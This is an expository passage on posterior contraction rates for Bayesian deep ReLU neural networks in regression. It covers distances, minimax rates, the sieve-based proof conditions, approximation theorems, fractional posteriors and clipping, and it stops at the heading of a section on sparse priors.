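# Posterior contraction rates for Bayesian deep neural networks in regression and classification

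## What a contraction rate says about a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fitted value for each. The user chooses a prior distribution before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule updates it with the data to give the posterior. Each draw of weights from the posterior gives one function from inputs to outputs, so the posterior also defines a distribution over functions. The center of this distribution can serve as a prediction and its spread as a measure of uncertainty. A posterior contraction rate describes how fast the distribution concentrates around the true function as the sample size n grows. Statisticians had general theorems about such rates by 2000, and *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning* (Polson and Ročková, 2018) applied them to deep networks.

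### The network, the data and the posterior

Most of these theorems concern feedforward networks with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function $\rho(x)=\max(0,x)$ applied to each coordinate. Such a network alternates affine maps with ReLUs:

$$f_\theta = A_{L+1}\circ\rho\circ A_L\circ\cdots\circ\rho\circ A_1,\qquad A_l(y)=W_l\,y+v_l .$$

The input has d coordinates, each scaled to lie in [0,1]. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, and the width of a layer is its number of units. The depth and widths together are called the architecture. The vector θ collects all the weights, which are the entries of the matrices $W_l$ and the shift vectors $v_l$. For example, a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output has 150 matrix entries and 21 shifts, so 171 weights. The number of nonzero weights is s.

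A prior on θ induces a prior Π on the functions $f_\theta$. The theorems are about the functions because different weight vectors can give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer changes θ but not $f_\theta$, and so does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. If the prior treats the units alike, the posterior will not concentrate on one weight vector, however much data there is.

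For the data, the standard model is regression with independent observations,

$$Y_i=f_0(X_i)+\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i\sim N(0,1)\ \text{independent},\quad i=1,\dots,n,$$

where $f_0$ is the unknown true function. Polson and Ročková use a fixed design: the inputs are given numbers and only the noise is random. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, use a random design, in which the inputs are independent draws from a distribution $P_X$. The difference matters for what "close to $f_0$" can mean. Unit noise variance is mostly a convenience. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, for instance, put a prior on the variance as well, supported on a known interval.

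The likelihood is the density of the observed outputs for a given f. With Gaussian noise it depends on f only through the residual sum of squares, and Bayes' formula gives any set A of functions the posterior probability

$$\Pi(A\mid \text{data})=\frac{\int_A \exp\{-\tfrac12\sum_i (Y_i-f(X_i))^2\}\,d\Pi(f)}{\int \exp\{-\tfrac12\sum_i (Y_i-f(X_i))^2\}\,d\Pi(f)} .$$

Under random design the law $P_X$ cancels from the ratio, so the same formula serves both cases. (Some later results need a fractional posterior, with the likelihood raised to a power η below 1, and classification replaces the Gaussian likelihood by a Bernoulli one.)

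### The definition

In a one-parameter example with n observations from $N(\theta_0,1)$ and the prior $N(0,1)$ on the mean, the posterior is normal with mean $n\bar X/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$. At n = 10,000, its standard deviation is about 0.01, and its centre is typically about 0.01 from $\theta_0$. Both the standard deviation and this distance shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. The prior has the same weight as one extra observation, so its influence fades as n grows.

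For functions, a sequence $\varepsilon_n\to0$ is a contraction rate at $f_0$ if, for a large enough constant M,

$$E_{f_0}\,\Pi\big(f:\ \mathrm{dist}(f,f_0)>M\varepsilon_n\mid \text{data}\big)\longrightarrow 0 .$$

The expectation is over data sets generated by $f_0$. Some authors let M be any sequence going to infinity, which barely weakens the statement. Others require convergence in probability instead of in expectation, which is equivalent because posterior probabilities lie between 0 and 1, as *Posterior Concentration of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Elliptic PDEs* (2026) notes for networks fitted to differential equations. A contraction rate is an upper bound, so if $\varepsilon_n$ is a contraction rate, any slower rate is too.

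A contraction rate is a frequentist statement about a Bayesian posterior. The function $f$ is random under the prior and posterior, but the expectation $E_{f_0}$ averages over repeated data sets generated from one fixed true function $f_0$. Castillo (2024) explains in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics* why the truth is held fixed. If it were drawn from the prior, every guarantee would hold relative to that prior, and two statisticians with different priors could reach quite different answers.

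Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior converges to the truth for all truths outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, so any prior on ReLU networks of a given architecture gives probability zero to the set of all smoothly curved functions, and Doob's theorem guarantees nothing for such targets. Even a natural-looking prior can fail, as Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 with one whose posterior does not converge to the truth. We therefore need results at a specified $f_0$, preferably ones that hold uniformly over a class of functions, with a supremum over $f_0$ in front of the expectation.

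### From the posterior to a point estimate

Contraction at rate $\varepsilon_n$ yields an estimator with error of order $\varepsilon_n$. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart give a short argument for this in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (2000). With M absorbed into $\varepsilon_n$, let $\hat f$ be the centre of the ball of radius $\varepsilon_n$ that holds the most posterior probability. The ball of the same radius around $f_0$ holds nearly all of the posterior probability, so the ball around $\hat f$ must too. Two disjoint balls cannot both hold nearly all of it, so these two overlap and $\hat f$ lies within $2\varepsilon_n$ of $f_0$.

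In practice people average posterior draws, and for the posterior mean $\bar f$ the guarantee takes a little more. If the distance never exceeds B and its square is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{dist}(\bar f,f_0)^2\le M^2\varepsilon_n^2+B^2\,\Pi\big(\mathrm{dist}(f,f_0)>M\varepsilon_n\mid\text{data}\big).$$

The last term tends to zero by contraction, but for the posterior mean to keep the rate, it must do so at least as fast as $\varepsilon_n^2$, which the definition does not guarantee. Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007), in *Convergence rates of posterior distributions for noniid observations*, obtain this speed under a somewhat stronger condition on the prior near $f_0$. The bound B also matters because functions with very large values can make the mean inaccurate even if their posterior probability is small enough for the posterior to contract.

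The ball argument also implies that no posterior can contract uniformly over a class faster than the best estimator converges. A good point estimate does not by itself imply contraction, since a posterior can be centred near the truth and still be wide. Liu and Li (2020), in *Equivalence of Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions and Bayes Estimators for Functions*, prove that implication for regression with Gaussian process priors, under conditions on the covariance kernel. Their proof uses the closed form of a Gaussian posterior, which finite networks with random weights do not have, so contraction for networks has to be proved directly.

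### Consistency, the weaker property

A posterior is consistent if its mass outside every fixed neighbourhood of the truth tends to zero. Herbert Lee, in *Consistency of Posterior Distributions for Neural Networks* (2000), proved this for feedforward networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. He treated regression as density estimation, used bracketing entropy (a count of the pairs of functions needed to sandwich every density in the model) to bound the model's size, deduced consistency in Hellinger distance, and translated the result back to regression. The proof covers networks whose number of hidden units grows with n, and networks where that number is unknown and has a prior. *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* notes that consistency holds for many priors on such networks.

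Consistency holds so broadly that it cannot distinguish a good prior from a nearly useless one. For example, an error of $1/\log\log n$ is compatible with consistency because it tends to zero, but it falls only from 0.38 to 0.30 as n grows from a million to a trillion. Contraction rates can make this distinction, and Polson and Ročková added them, along with depth and the ReLU.

### Which distance

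The definition leaves the distance open, and theorems that quote the same $\varepsilon_n$ may differ in strength because of it. Four distances recur.

The empirical $L^2$ distance compares functions at the observed inputs only:

$$\|f-g\|_n^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

Polson and Ročková state their theorem in the empirical $L^2$ distance, which measures error only at the n observed inputs. The $L^2(P_X)$ distance, $\|f-g\|^2_{L^2(P_X)}=\int(f-g)^2\,dP_X$, measures error at a new input from the same source, which is usually what a user of the network wants to know. A function can agree with $f_0$ at all n inputs but differ greatly from it elsewhere, so it can be close to $f_0$ in the empirical distance and far from it in $L^2(P_X)$. Extending the theorem to $L^2(P_X)$ therefore takes a separate argument that holds uniformly over the model.

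Hellinger distance compares the distributions of the data that two functions produce. For densities p and q,

$$h^2(p,q)=\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2\,d\mu ,$$

which never exceeds 2. It is the natural choice when the likelihood is not Gaussian, because the general theory supplies the statistical tests that the proofs need in this distance. For observations that are independent without being identically distributed, as under fixed design, Ghosal and van der Vaart average the squared Hellinger distance over the observations.

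The Rényi divergence of order η between 0 and 1,

$$D_\eta(p,q)=-\frac{1}{1-\eta}\log\int p^{\eta}q^{1-\eta}\,d\mu ,$$

comes with fractional posteriors, where its order equals the power on the likelihood. It behaves like a squared distance, so a rate $\varepsilon_n$ corresponds to a divergence of order $\varepsilon_n^2$. At order 1/2 it equals $-2\log(1-h^2/2)$, which is at least $h^2$, and changing the order within (0,1) changes only constants.

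In Gaussian regression with fixed design, the Rényi divergence per observation is exactly $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|f-g\|_n^2$, so contraction in Rényi divergence is equivalent to contraction in the empirical $L^2$ norm. With random design, $L^2(P_X)$ is the stronger distance because contraction in it implies contraction in Rényi divergence and in Hellinger distance. The converse fails for unbounded functions. Suppose $f$ differs from $f_0$ by 100 on one percent of inputs and agrees with it elsewhere. The $L^2(P_X)$ distance is then 10, but the squared Hellinger distance is only 0.02 and the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 is barely larger. When the gap is this large, both depend almost entirely on the fraction of inputs where the functions differ.

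The usual remedy is clipping, which truncates the values of f to a bounded interval. If $|f|$ and $|f_0|$ stay below a bound F, Castillo and Egels show that

$$D_\eta(f,f_0)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{2}\,e^{-2F^2\eta(1-\eta)}\,\|f-f_0\|^2_{L^2(P_X)} ,$$

so a Rényi rate carries over to $L^2(P_X)$ with the same power of n. The constant can be dreadful. At η = 1/2 the exponential factor is 0.61 for F = 1 and about 0.000004 for F = 5. The user must also know some upper bound on $|f_0|$ in order to clip safely, an assumption that is common in this literature.

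### Smoothness and the best possible rate

How small can $\varepsilon_n$ be? With no restriction on $f_0$ the question has no useful answer, since a function could do anything between the observed inputs. The standard restriction is Hölder smoothness β, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. Let k be the largest integer strictly below β. A function is in the β-Hölder ball of radius F if its partial derivatives up to order k are bounded and those of order k satisfy

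$$|\partial^k f(x)-\partial^k f(y)|\le F\,|x-y|^{\beta-k},$$

with F bounding the sum of all these quantities. For β = 1 this means that f is bounded and has bounded slopes (a Lipschitz condition); for β = 2 the first derivatives are Lipschitz too.

The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error over the class, $\inf_T\sup_{f}E_f\,\mathrm{dist}(T,f)$, where T ranges over all estimators, Bayesian or otherwise. For β-Hölder functions of d variables in $L^2$ distance it is of order

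$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

A rough calculation shows where the exponent in the rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ comes from. For β at most 1, suppose we divide the input cube into cells of side $b$ and estimate $f$ in each cell by the average output there. Within a cell, $f$ varies by about $b^\beta$. The cell contains about $nb^d$ observations, so the noise in the average is about $(nb^d)^{-1/2}$. Setting the two errors equal gives $b=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ and an error of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. For larger β, local polynomials replace the averages and the balance is the same. The rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ quoted in some papers is for squared error.

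The dimension enters because the number of cells, $b^{-d}$, explodes with d. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rate works out as follows.

| β | d | Rate | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.046 | 0.010 | 8 times as much |
| 2 | 4 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.10 | 0.032 | 16 times |
| 2 | 10 | $n^{-1/7}$ | 0.27 | 0.14 | 128 times |
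| 1 | 10 | $n^{-1/12}$ | 0.46 | 0.32 | 4,096 times |

With two derivatives and four inputs, ten thousand observations bring the rate down to 0.1. With one derivative and ten inputs, a million observations leave it at 0.32, and reaching 0.1 would take a trillion. This is the curse of dimensionality, and ten inputs is very few for deep learning. The missing constants could change the entries substantially, so they do not predict actual error, but the last column does not depend on constants. The bound applies to every estimator, so no prior or architecture can beat it. A faster rate requires assuming more about $f_0$, either more smoothness (β = 5 would restore $n^{-1/4}$ at d = 10) or a structure such as a composition of functions of few variables each.

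### Adaptation

The minimax rate is much easier to attain when β is known. Castillo works through a case in which every quantity has a closed form. The coefficients of a function of one variable are observed with noise, and they have independent Gaussian priors whose variances decay like $k^{-1-2a}$, where a is the smoothness the prior presumes. The posterior contracts at $n^{-\min(a,\beta)/(2a+1)}$, up to a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly. Unlike in the one-parameter example, the effect of the prior does not disappear as n grows. If the true smoothness β is 1 and n = 1,000,000, the rate is 0.01 for a = 1, 0.03 for a = 1/2, and 0.14 for a = 3.

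In a neural network, model size plays the role of $a$. According to the approximation results that Lee and colleagues use, a sparse network needs about $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ nonzero weights, up to a logarithmic factor, to approximate a β-smooth function well enough. At d = 4 and n = 10,000, that is about 100 weights for β = 2 and about 460 for β = 1, so a user who does not know β cannot tell which size to choose.

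A prior is adaptive if its posterior contracts at the near-minimax rate (the minimax rate up to a power of $\log n$) even though the prior is constructed without knowing the smoothness or any lower intrinsic dimension of $f_0$. Lee and colleagues consider adaptivity a key advantage of the Bayesian approach, along with quantifying predictive uncertainty. In their comparison, the leading non-Bayesian theorems for deep networks all require the architecture to be tuned to the unknown smoothness, while the Bayesian theorems do not.

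The logarithmic factor in the rate may be avoidable, though. The review *Bayesian adaptation* (2014) reports that almost all adaptive priors in the wider literature have rates with extra logarithmic factors, but that a specially built block prior of Gao and Zhou (2013) avoids them in several classical models. These factors are negligible asymptotically, but at n = 10,000 a single factor of log n is 9.2, which turns the 0.1 in the table into 0.92.

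## How a rate is proved: approximation, prior mass and model size

A proof of a contraction rate has to show that one integral in Bayes' formula is much smaller than another. Take fixed design, write $h=f-f_0$, and divide the likelihood of f by the likelihood of the truth. The posterior probability of a set A of functions is then

$$\Pi(A\mid\text{data})=\frac{\int_A R_n(f)\,d\Pi(f)}{\int R_n(f)\,d\Pi(f)},\qquad R_n(f)=\exp\Big\{\sum_i\xi_i h(x_i)-\tfrac12\sum_i h(x_i)^2\Big\}.$$

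If f is at distance ε from $f_0$ in the empirical norm, $\log R_n(f)$ is normal with mean $-n\varepsilon^2/2$ and variance $n\varepsilon^2$. At n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, for example, the mean is −50 and the standard deviation is 10. The quantity $n\varepsilon_n^2$ sets the scale for the proof. The prior can give functions close to $f_0$ a probability as small as $e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$, because the data can offset a factor of that size.

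The denominator is the easy part. Suppose the prior gives probability $e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$ to the ball of radius $\varepsilon_n$ around $f_0$, and keep only that ball in the integral. By Jensen's inequality, the log of the average of $R_n$ over the ball is at least the average of $\log R_n$, which is a normal variable with mean at least $-n\varepsilon_n^2/2$ and variance at most $n\varepsilon_n^2$. So the denominator is at least $e^{-(C+1)n\varepsilon_n^2}$, except on an event of probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2/8}$. (Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, write this step out in full.)

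The numerator is harder because the expected value of $R_n(f)$ is exactly 1 for every $f$, however far $f$ is from the truth. In the example above, $R_n(f)$ is typically around $e^{-50}$, and its mean is 1 only because of very rare data sets in which the noise looks like $f-f_0$. These data sets hardly matter for a single $f$, but if the model is rich enough, then for almost every data set it contains some $f$ for which the noise looks like $f-f_0$. A proof has to rule out this overfitting.

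### The three conditions

The theorem of Ghosal and van der Vaart does so with a sieve $\mathcal F_n$, a subset of the model that grows with n but stays small enough to control. In the form that Polson and Ročková use for networks, it has three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{covering:} && \sup_{\varepsilon>\varepsilon_n}\log N\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{36},\{f\in\mathcal F_n:\|f-f_0\|_n<\varepsilon\},\|\cdot\|_n\big)\le n\varepsilon_n^2,\\
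&\text{prior mass:} && \Pi\big(\|f-f_0\|_n\le\varepsilon_n\big)\ge e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2},\\
&\text{remainder:} && \Pi\big(f\notin\mathcal F_n\big)=o\big(e^{-(C+2)n\varepsilon_n^2}\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $N(r,A,\|\cdot\|_n)$ is the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius r that together cover A.

The covering condition prevents overfitting inside the sieve. Take a function $f_1$ at distance r from $f_0$, and consider the test that rejects $f_0$ when $\sum_i(Y_i-f_0(x_i))(f_1(x_i)-f_0(x_i))$ exceeds $nr^2/2$. If $f_0$ is true, the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most $e^{-nr^2/8}$. If the truth is any function within r/4 of $f_1$, the test fails to reject $f_0$ with probability at most $e^{-nr^2/32}$, so one test works for the whole ball around $f_1$. To test against all functions at distance about $M\varepsilon_n$, we cover them with such balls, run one test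 per ball, and reject $f_0$ if any test rejects it. The probability of a false rejection is then at most the number of balls times $e^{-M^2n\varepsilon_n^2/8}$. This bound is small for large M if the number of balls is at most exponential in $n\varepsilon_n^2$, which the covering condition ensures.

These tests are used only in the proof. On data sets where the combined test does not reject $f_0$, the expected contribution of a distant f to the numerator falls from 1 to the probability that the test misses f, which is exponentially small.

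The prior mass condition ensures that the prior puts enough probability near the truth, and we have already used it to bound the denominator. The remainder condition covers functions outside the sieve, for which there are no tests. We know only that $R_n(f)$ has mean 1 for these functions, so their expected contribution to the numerator equals their prior probability. That probability must be far below the denominator, which is why the exponent is C+2. With C = 1 and an allowance of 100, the prior probability of everything outside the sieve must be well below $e^{-200}$, and the condition requires $e^{-300}$.

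The conditions require a trade-off in network size. A larger network can approximate $f_0$ more closely, which helps with prior mass, but it also has more weights to cover. The rate is the smallest $\varepsilon_n$ at which a prior can satisfy all three conditions.

The proof uses independence of the data in two places. First, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected log-likelihood ratio) and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio both add up over independent observations. A ball of radius ε therefore contributes at least its prior mass times $e^{-Cn\varepsilon^2}$ to the lower bound on the denominator, for some constant C. Second, the error probabilities of the tests fall exponentially in n only if the noise averages out. If all n outputs shared one random error on top of their own, no amount of data could distinguish it from a vertical shift of f. The observations need not be identically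 distributed, so the inputs can be fixed. For Markov chains, Ghosal and van der Vaart recover bounds of the same order by assuming that dependence fades fast enough along the chain.

### Two approximation theorems

A smooth $f_0$ is generally not a ReLU network, so verifying the prior mass condition takes two steps. The first is to find a network close to $f_0$, and the second is to show that the prior assigns enough probability to weights near that network's weights. Most papers take the approximating network from one of two theorems.

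Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, uses sparse networks with weights of at most 1 in absolute value. He bounds the weights because trained networks usually have small ones, whereas earlier theory often needed weights that grow without limit. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network regression estimates*, use much narrower, fully connected networks. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors on the weights*, state the two results side by side. The comparison below is in terms of the approximation accuracy δ in supremum norm and omits constants.

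| | Schmidt-Hieber | Kohler and Langer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | log(1/δ) | log(1/δ) |
| Width | $\delta^{-d/\beta}$ | $\delta^{-d/(2\beta)}$ |
| Weights in the full architecture | $\delta^{-2d/\beta}\log(1/\delta)$ | $\delta^{-d/\beta}\log(1/\delta)$ |
| Nonzero weights | $\delta^{-d/\beta}\log(1/\delta)$ | up to all of them |
| Largest weight | 1 | $\delta^{-1/\beta}$ |

For β = 1, d = 1 and δ = 0.01, the sparse network has width 100 and about 10,000 possible weights per layer, but only about 100 of these are nonzero. The fully connected network has width 10 and about 100 weights per layer, but some may be as large as 100. The number of nonzero weights is of the same order in both networks.

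Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires a prior over which few weights are nonzero, because a fully connected network of the same width is far too large for the covering condition. Kohler and Langer's theorem requires a prior that allows for large weights. A standard normal density at 100 is $e^{-5000}$ times its value at zero, so a single such weight would use fifty times an allowance of 100 in the exponent, whereas the Cauchy density at 100 is about $e^{-10}$. Kong and Kim later proved an approximation theorem for fully connected networks whose weights stay below a fixed constant.

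A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and Schmidt-Hieber notes that methods based on piecewise linear approximation typically cannot exploit smoothness beyond 2. Depth overcomes this limit because composing layers can double the number of linear pieces at each step. A deep ReLU network can therefore approximate squares, and from squares products, with an error that falls exponentially in depth. Using products, it can approximate polynomials, and so local Taylor expansions of any order.

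The bound on the approximation error shows the same thing. As Polson and Ročková restate the theorem, with a size parameter N and width 12dN, the error is at most

$$(2\|f_0\|_{\mathcal H^\beta}+1)\,3^{d+1}\,\frac Nn+\|f_0\|_{\mathcal H^\beta}\,2^\beta N^{-\beta/d},$$

where $\|f_0\|_{\mathcal H^\beta}$ is the Hölder norm, the sum of bounds in the definition of Hölder smoothness. The term in $N^{-\beta/d}$ is the error of the local polynomials. The term in N/n comes from computing products inexactly, and it is really $N2^{-m}$ with m set to $\log_2 n$, where the depth grows in proportion to m. A depth of order log n is therefore enough to make the product error negligible.

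The constants in the restated theorem are very large. For β = 1, d = 1 and n = 1,000,000, it gives a depth of 32 and allows up to 12,032N nonzero weights. At N = 100 that is 1.2 million weights, more than the number of observations. But a function with slope at most 1 can be approximated to within 0.01 by joining its values at 51 equally spaced points with straight lines, and a network with one hidden layer of about 50 units can do this. The theorem gives the right exponents, but it is not a guide to how large a network to use at a given n.

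### How errors in the weights spread

The approximating network is a single point in weight space, and a continuous prior gives it probability zero. The proof therefore needs a neighbourhood of that point, which requires knowing how far each weight can move before the function changes by ε.

Consider a layer in which each unit has r inputs and weights of at most 1. If every input is off by e, the output of a unit can be off by re, and the next layer can multiply this by its own width again. So an error in an early weight can grow by a factor of the width at every later layer. If all weights move by at most τ, the worst-case change in the function is

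$$\tau\,(L+1)\,V,\qquad V=\prod_{l=0}^{L+1}(p_l+1),$$

where $p_l$ is the width of layer l, with the input and output included. Polson and Ročková accordingly ask that every nonzero weight be within $\varepsilon_n/(2V(L+1))$ of its target.

For one input, 14 hidden layers of 100 units and ε = 0.01, this means a precision of about $7\times10^{-33}$. Such a small number is workable because the proof depends on the logarithm of the prior probability. Under a uniform prior on [−1,1], a weight is this close to its target with probability about $e^{-74}$, so each weight uses about 74 of the allowance. The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that all errors reinforce one another and because most units in a sparse network have far fewer inputs than the width suggests.

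With a single hidden layer, errors in the weights do not compound across layers. For k hidden units whose approximating network has incoming weights and biases of at most 1, Nguyen and colleagues bound the change in the network's output by $(d+1)\,\tau\,(2k+A)$, where A is the sum of the absolute output weights. With one input, 100 units and A = 200, which is enough to approximate a function with slope at most 1, τ can be as large as $6\times10^{-6}$ while keeping the change below 0.005. Each weight then adds about $\log(1/\tau) \approx 12$ to the negative log prior mass.

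The proofs keep the depth L near log n to control both the prior mass and the approximation error. Each weight adds roughly L times the log of the width to the bound on the negative log prior mass. At depth of order log n, this is of order log² n, which changes the rate only by a power of log n. With $\sqrt n$ layers, each weight would add more than $\sqrt n$, and the bound on the rate would be polynomially worse. With far fewer than log n layers, the product error in the approximation theorem would no longer be negligible.

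### A worked budget, and where the log factor comes from

Take β = 1, d = 1 and n = 1,000,000, for which the minimax rate is 0.01 up to a constant. Suppose an ε-accurate network needs 1/ε weights, each within $10^{-6}$ of its target. That precision adds $\log(10^6)=13.8$ per weight to the negative log prior mass. Both figures ignore constants, but the one-layer calculation above suggests they are reasonable. With C = 1, the prior mass condition requires the total over all weights to be at most $n\varepsilon^2$.

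| ε | Weights | Cost | Allowance nε² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,380 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 690 | 400 |
| 0.024 | 42 | 576 | 576 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 276 | 2,500 |

At the minimax rate the cost is nearly fourteen times the allowance. The two balance near ε = 0.024. If each weight had cost 1 instead of 13.8, they would have balanced at exactly 0.01, so the whole difference comes from the precision of the weights. In general we solve

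$$\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}\log n=n\varepsilon^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon=\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues prove this rate for a fractional posterior on one-hidden-layer networks with β at most 1. The log factor increases the number of observations needed to bring ε down to 0.01 from one million to nearly 17 million.

The covering condition involves the same calculation. Cutting $[-1,1]^{100}$ into boxes of half-width $10^{-6}$ gives $10^{600}$ boxes, and the log of that number is again about 1,380. The two results match because, under a uniform prior, the probability of one box is one divided by the number of boxes.

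For deep sparse networks, the negative log prior mass is larger. At 74 per weight, approximation error and prior mass would balance at about 0.042. The prior must also put mass on the right connections, and choosing 100 positions out of 10,000 adds another 557. In Polson and Ročková's proof both terms are of order $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}\log^2 n$, which is why their rate is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^{\delta}n$ with δ > 1. In this example that rate is more than 0.138. Putting a prior on the width as well can add much less. If width k has probability $2^{-k}$, width 42 adds only 29.

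The log factor may be an artefact of the proof. Nguyen and colleagues say that their estimates do not show it to be necessary. The calculation includes only weights in one narrow box around one approximating network and omits all the other weight vectors that give equally good functions. Comparing the prior mass near the truth with 1 could also be too crude.

Ghosal and van der Vaart's original, more refined condition compares the prior probability of functions at distance between $j\varepsilon_n$ and $2j\varepsilon_n$ from the true function with the probability of those within about $\varepsilon_n$. They apply it to regression on one input with splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces), putting standard normal priors on about $n^{1/(2\beta+1)}$ coefficients. Both probabilities contain a factor of order $\varepsilon_n$ to the power of the number of coefficients, which cancels in the ratio.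 The posterior therefore contracts at $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ with no log factor, although the user has to know β to choose the number of coefficients. The factors cancel because the distance between two splines is proportional, up to constants, to the distance between their coefficients. Networks have no such relation, since very different weights can give the same function.

### Fractional posteriors: prior mass is enough

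The remainder condition is a problem for heavy-tailed priors. If, as before, the probability outside the sieve has to be below $e^{-300}$, the sieve only needs to contain values up to about 25 for a standard normal weight. For a Cauchy weight it must extend to about $e^{300}$. Covering that range at any useful precision adds more than 300 to the log covering number for each weight, so the covering condition fails.

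Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, show that the covering and remainder conditions become unnecessary if we raise the likelihood to a power η below 1. (According to *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023), Walker and Hjort had used the idea for consistency in 2001 and Zhang for rates in 2006.) The whole argument rests on one Gaussian integral. For any f,

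$$E_{f_0}R_n(f)^\eta=\exp\Big\{-\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}2\,n\|f-f_0\|_n^2\Big\}=e^{-(1-\eta)\,n\,D_\eta(f,f_0)},$$

where $D_\eta$ is the Rényi divergence per observation. The ordinary likelihood ratio has mean 1 however bad f is, but the mean of its η-th power is exponentially small for distant f. No tests are needed. Integrating over all f with $D_\eta(f,f_0)>J\varepsilon_n^2$, we find that the expected numerator is at most $e^{-(1-\eta)Jn\varepsilon_n^2}$, whatever the prior and however large the model. The denominator is at least $e^{-(C+\eta)n\varepsilon_n^2}$ with high probability, by the same Jensen argument as before. Dividing one by the other gives

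$$E_{f_0}\Pi^\eta\big(D_\eta(f,f_0)>J\varepsilon_n^2\mid\text{data}\big)\le e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2/8}+e^{-\{(1-\eta)J-C-\eta\}n\varepsilon_n^2},$$

which tends to zero as soon as $J>(C+\eta)/(1-\eta)$. With random inputs we also average over $P_X$, and Nguyen and colleagues obtain the same bound if the prior mass condition holds in supremum norm.

At η = 1 the exponent in the Gaussian integral is zero, so the argument gives no bound. As η approaches 1, the constant grows without limit. With C = 1 in fixed-design regression, the guaranteed radius around the truth is $3.5\,\varepsilon_n$ for η = 0.5, $6.5\,\varepsilon_n$ for η = 0.9, and $20\,\varepsilon_n$ for η = 0.99. A very small η also weakens the result, because the posterior then behaves as if there were only ηn observations. In an example with smoothness β on one input, *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* gives the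 rate as $(\eta n)^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}(1-\eta)^{-1/2}$. For β = 1 and η = 0.5, this is 1.8 times $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$.

The argument fails at η = 1 partly because of a weakness in the proof and partly because prior mass alone is insufficient for the ordinary posterior. For each fixed n, the fractional posterior converges to the ordinary one as η tends to 1. However, Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a counterexample in which the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the truth, yet the ordinary posterior tends to put all its mass at a Hellinger distance of about 0.77 from it. With the same prior and any fixed η below 1, the fractional posterior contracts at a rate of order $n^{-1/3}$. Some control of model size is therefore necessary at η = 1, although the covering and remainder conditions may be stronger than needed.

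Castillo and Egels take η below 1 for their heavy-tailed priors and describe the choice as mainly technical. *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses a specially built prior on the noise variance to return to the ordinary posterior.

### Clipping: from Rényi divergence to squared error

With fixed inputs, where Rényi divergence and squared error are equivalent, the fractional argument ends here. With random inputs the divergence is

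$$D_\eta(f,f_0)=-\frac1{1-\eta}\log E_X\exp\Big\{-\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}2\big(f(X)-f_0(X)\big)^2\Big\}.$$

Since this barely registers the size of very large gaps, the draws have to be clipped to an interval [−b, b] that contains the range of $f_0$. The constant in Castillo and Egels's comparison, which deteriorates exponentially in the square of the bound, turns out to be avoidable. Nguyen and colleagues show that the clipped function $C_bf$ satisfies

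$$\|C_bf-f_0\|^2_{L^2(P_X)}\le\frac{4(1-\eta)b^2}{1-e^{-2\eta(1-\eta)b^2}}\,D_\eta(f,f_0).$$

For η = 0.5 and b = 5, the factor is 50, compared with about a million from the earlier inequality. The proof uses only the concavity of $1-e^{-at}$ in t, which means its graph lies above the line segment joining any two of its points.

Without clipping, the posterior mean may not exist. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with one input variable and Cauchy weights. With positive posterior probability, the network has a single hidden unit that is active only to the right of the largest observed input. The likelihood then does not depend on that unit's output weight, so the weight keeps its Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The posterior mean is therefore undefined on an interval that contains no observed inputs.

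The user need not know a bound on $f_0$ in advance. For β at most 1, Nguyen and colleagues divide the input cube into $\lceil\log n\rceil^d$ equal cells, average the outputs in each, and clip at 2 plus the largest absolute average. For a million observations on one input, that means 14 cells. If the density of the inputs is bounded away from zero, this level exceeds $|f_0|$ everywhere with probability tending to one exponentially fast in n divided by the number of cells. Clipping does not take us outside ReLU networks either, since

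$$C_b(t)=\rho(t+b)-\rho(t-b)-b,$$

so a clipped draw is the same network with, in general, one more hidden layer. Whether the unclipped draws also contract in squared error under these priors is an open question.

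## Priors that set weights or nodes exactly to zero

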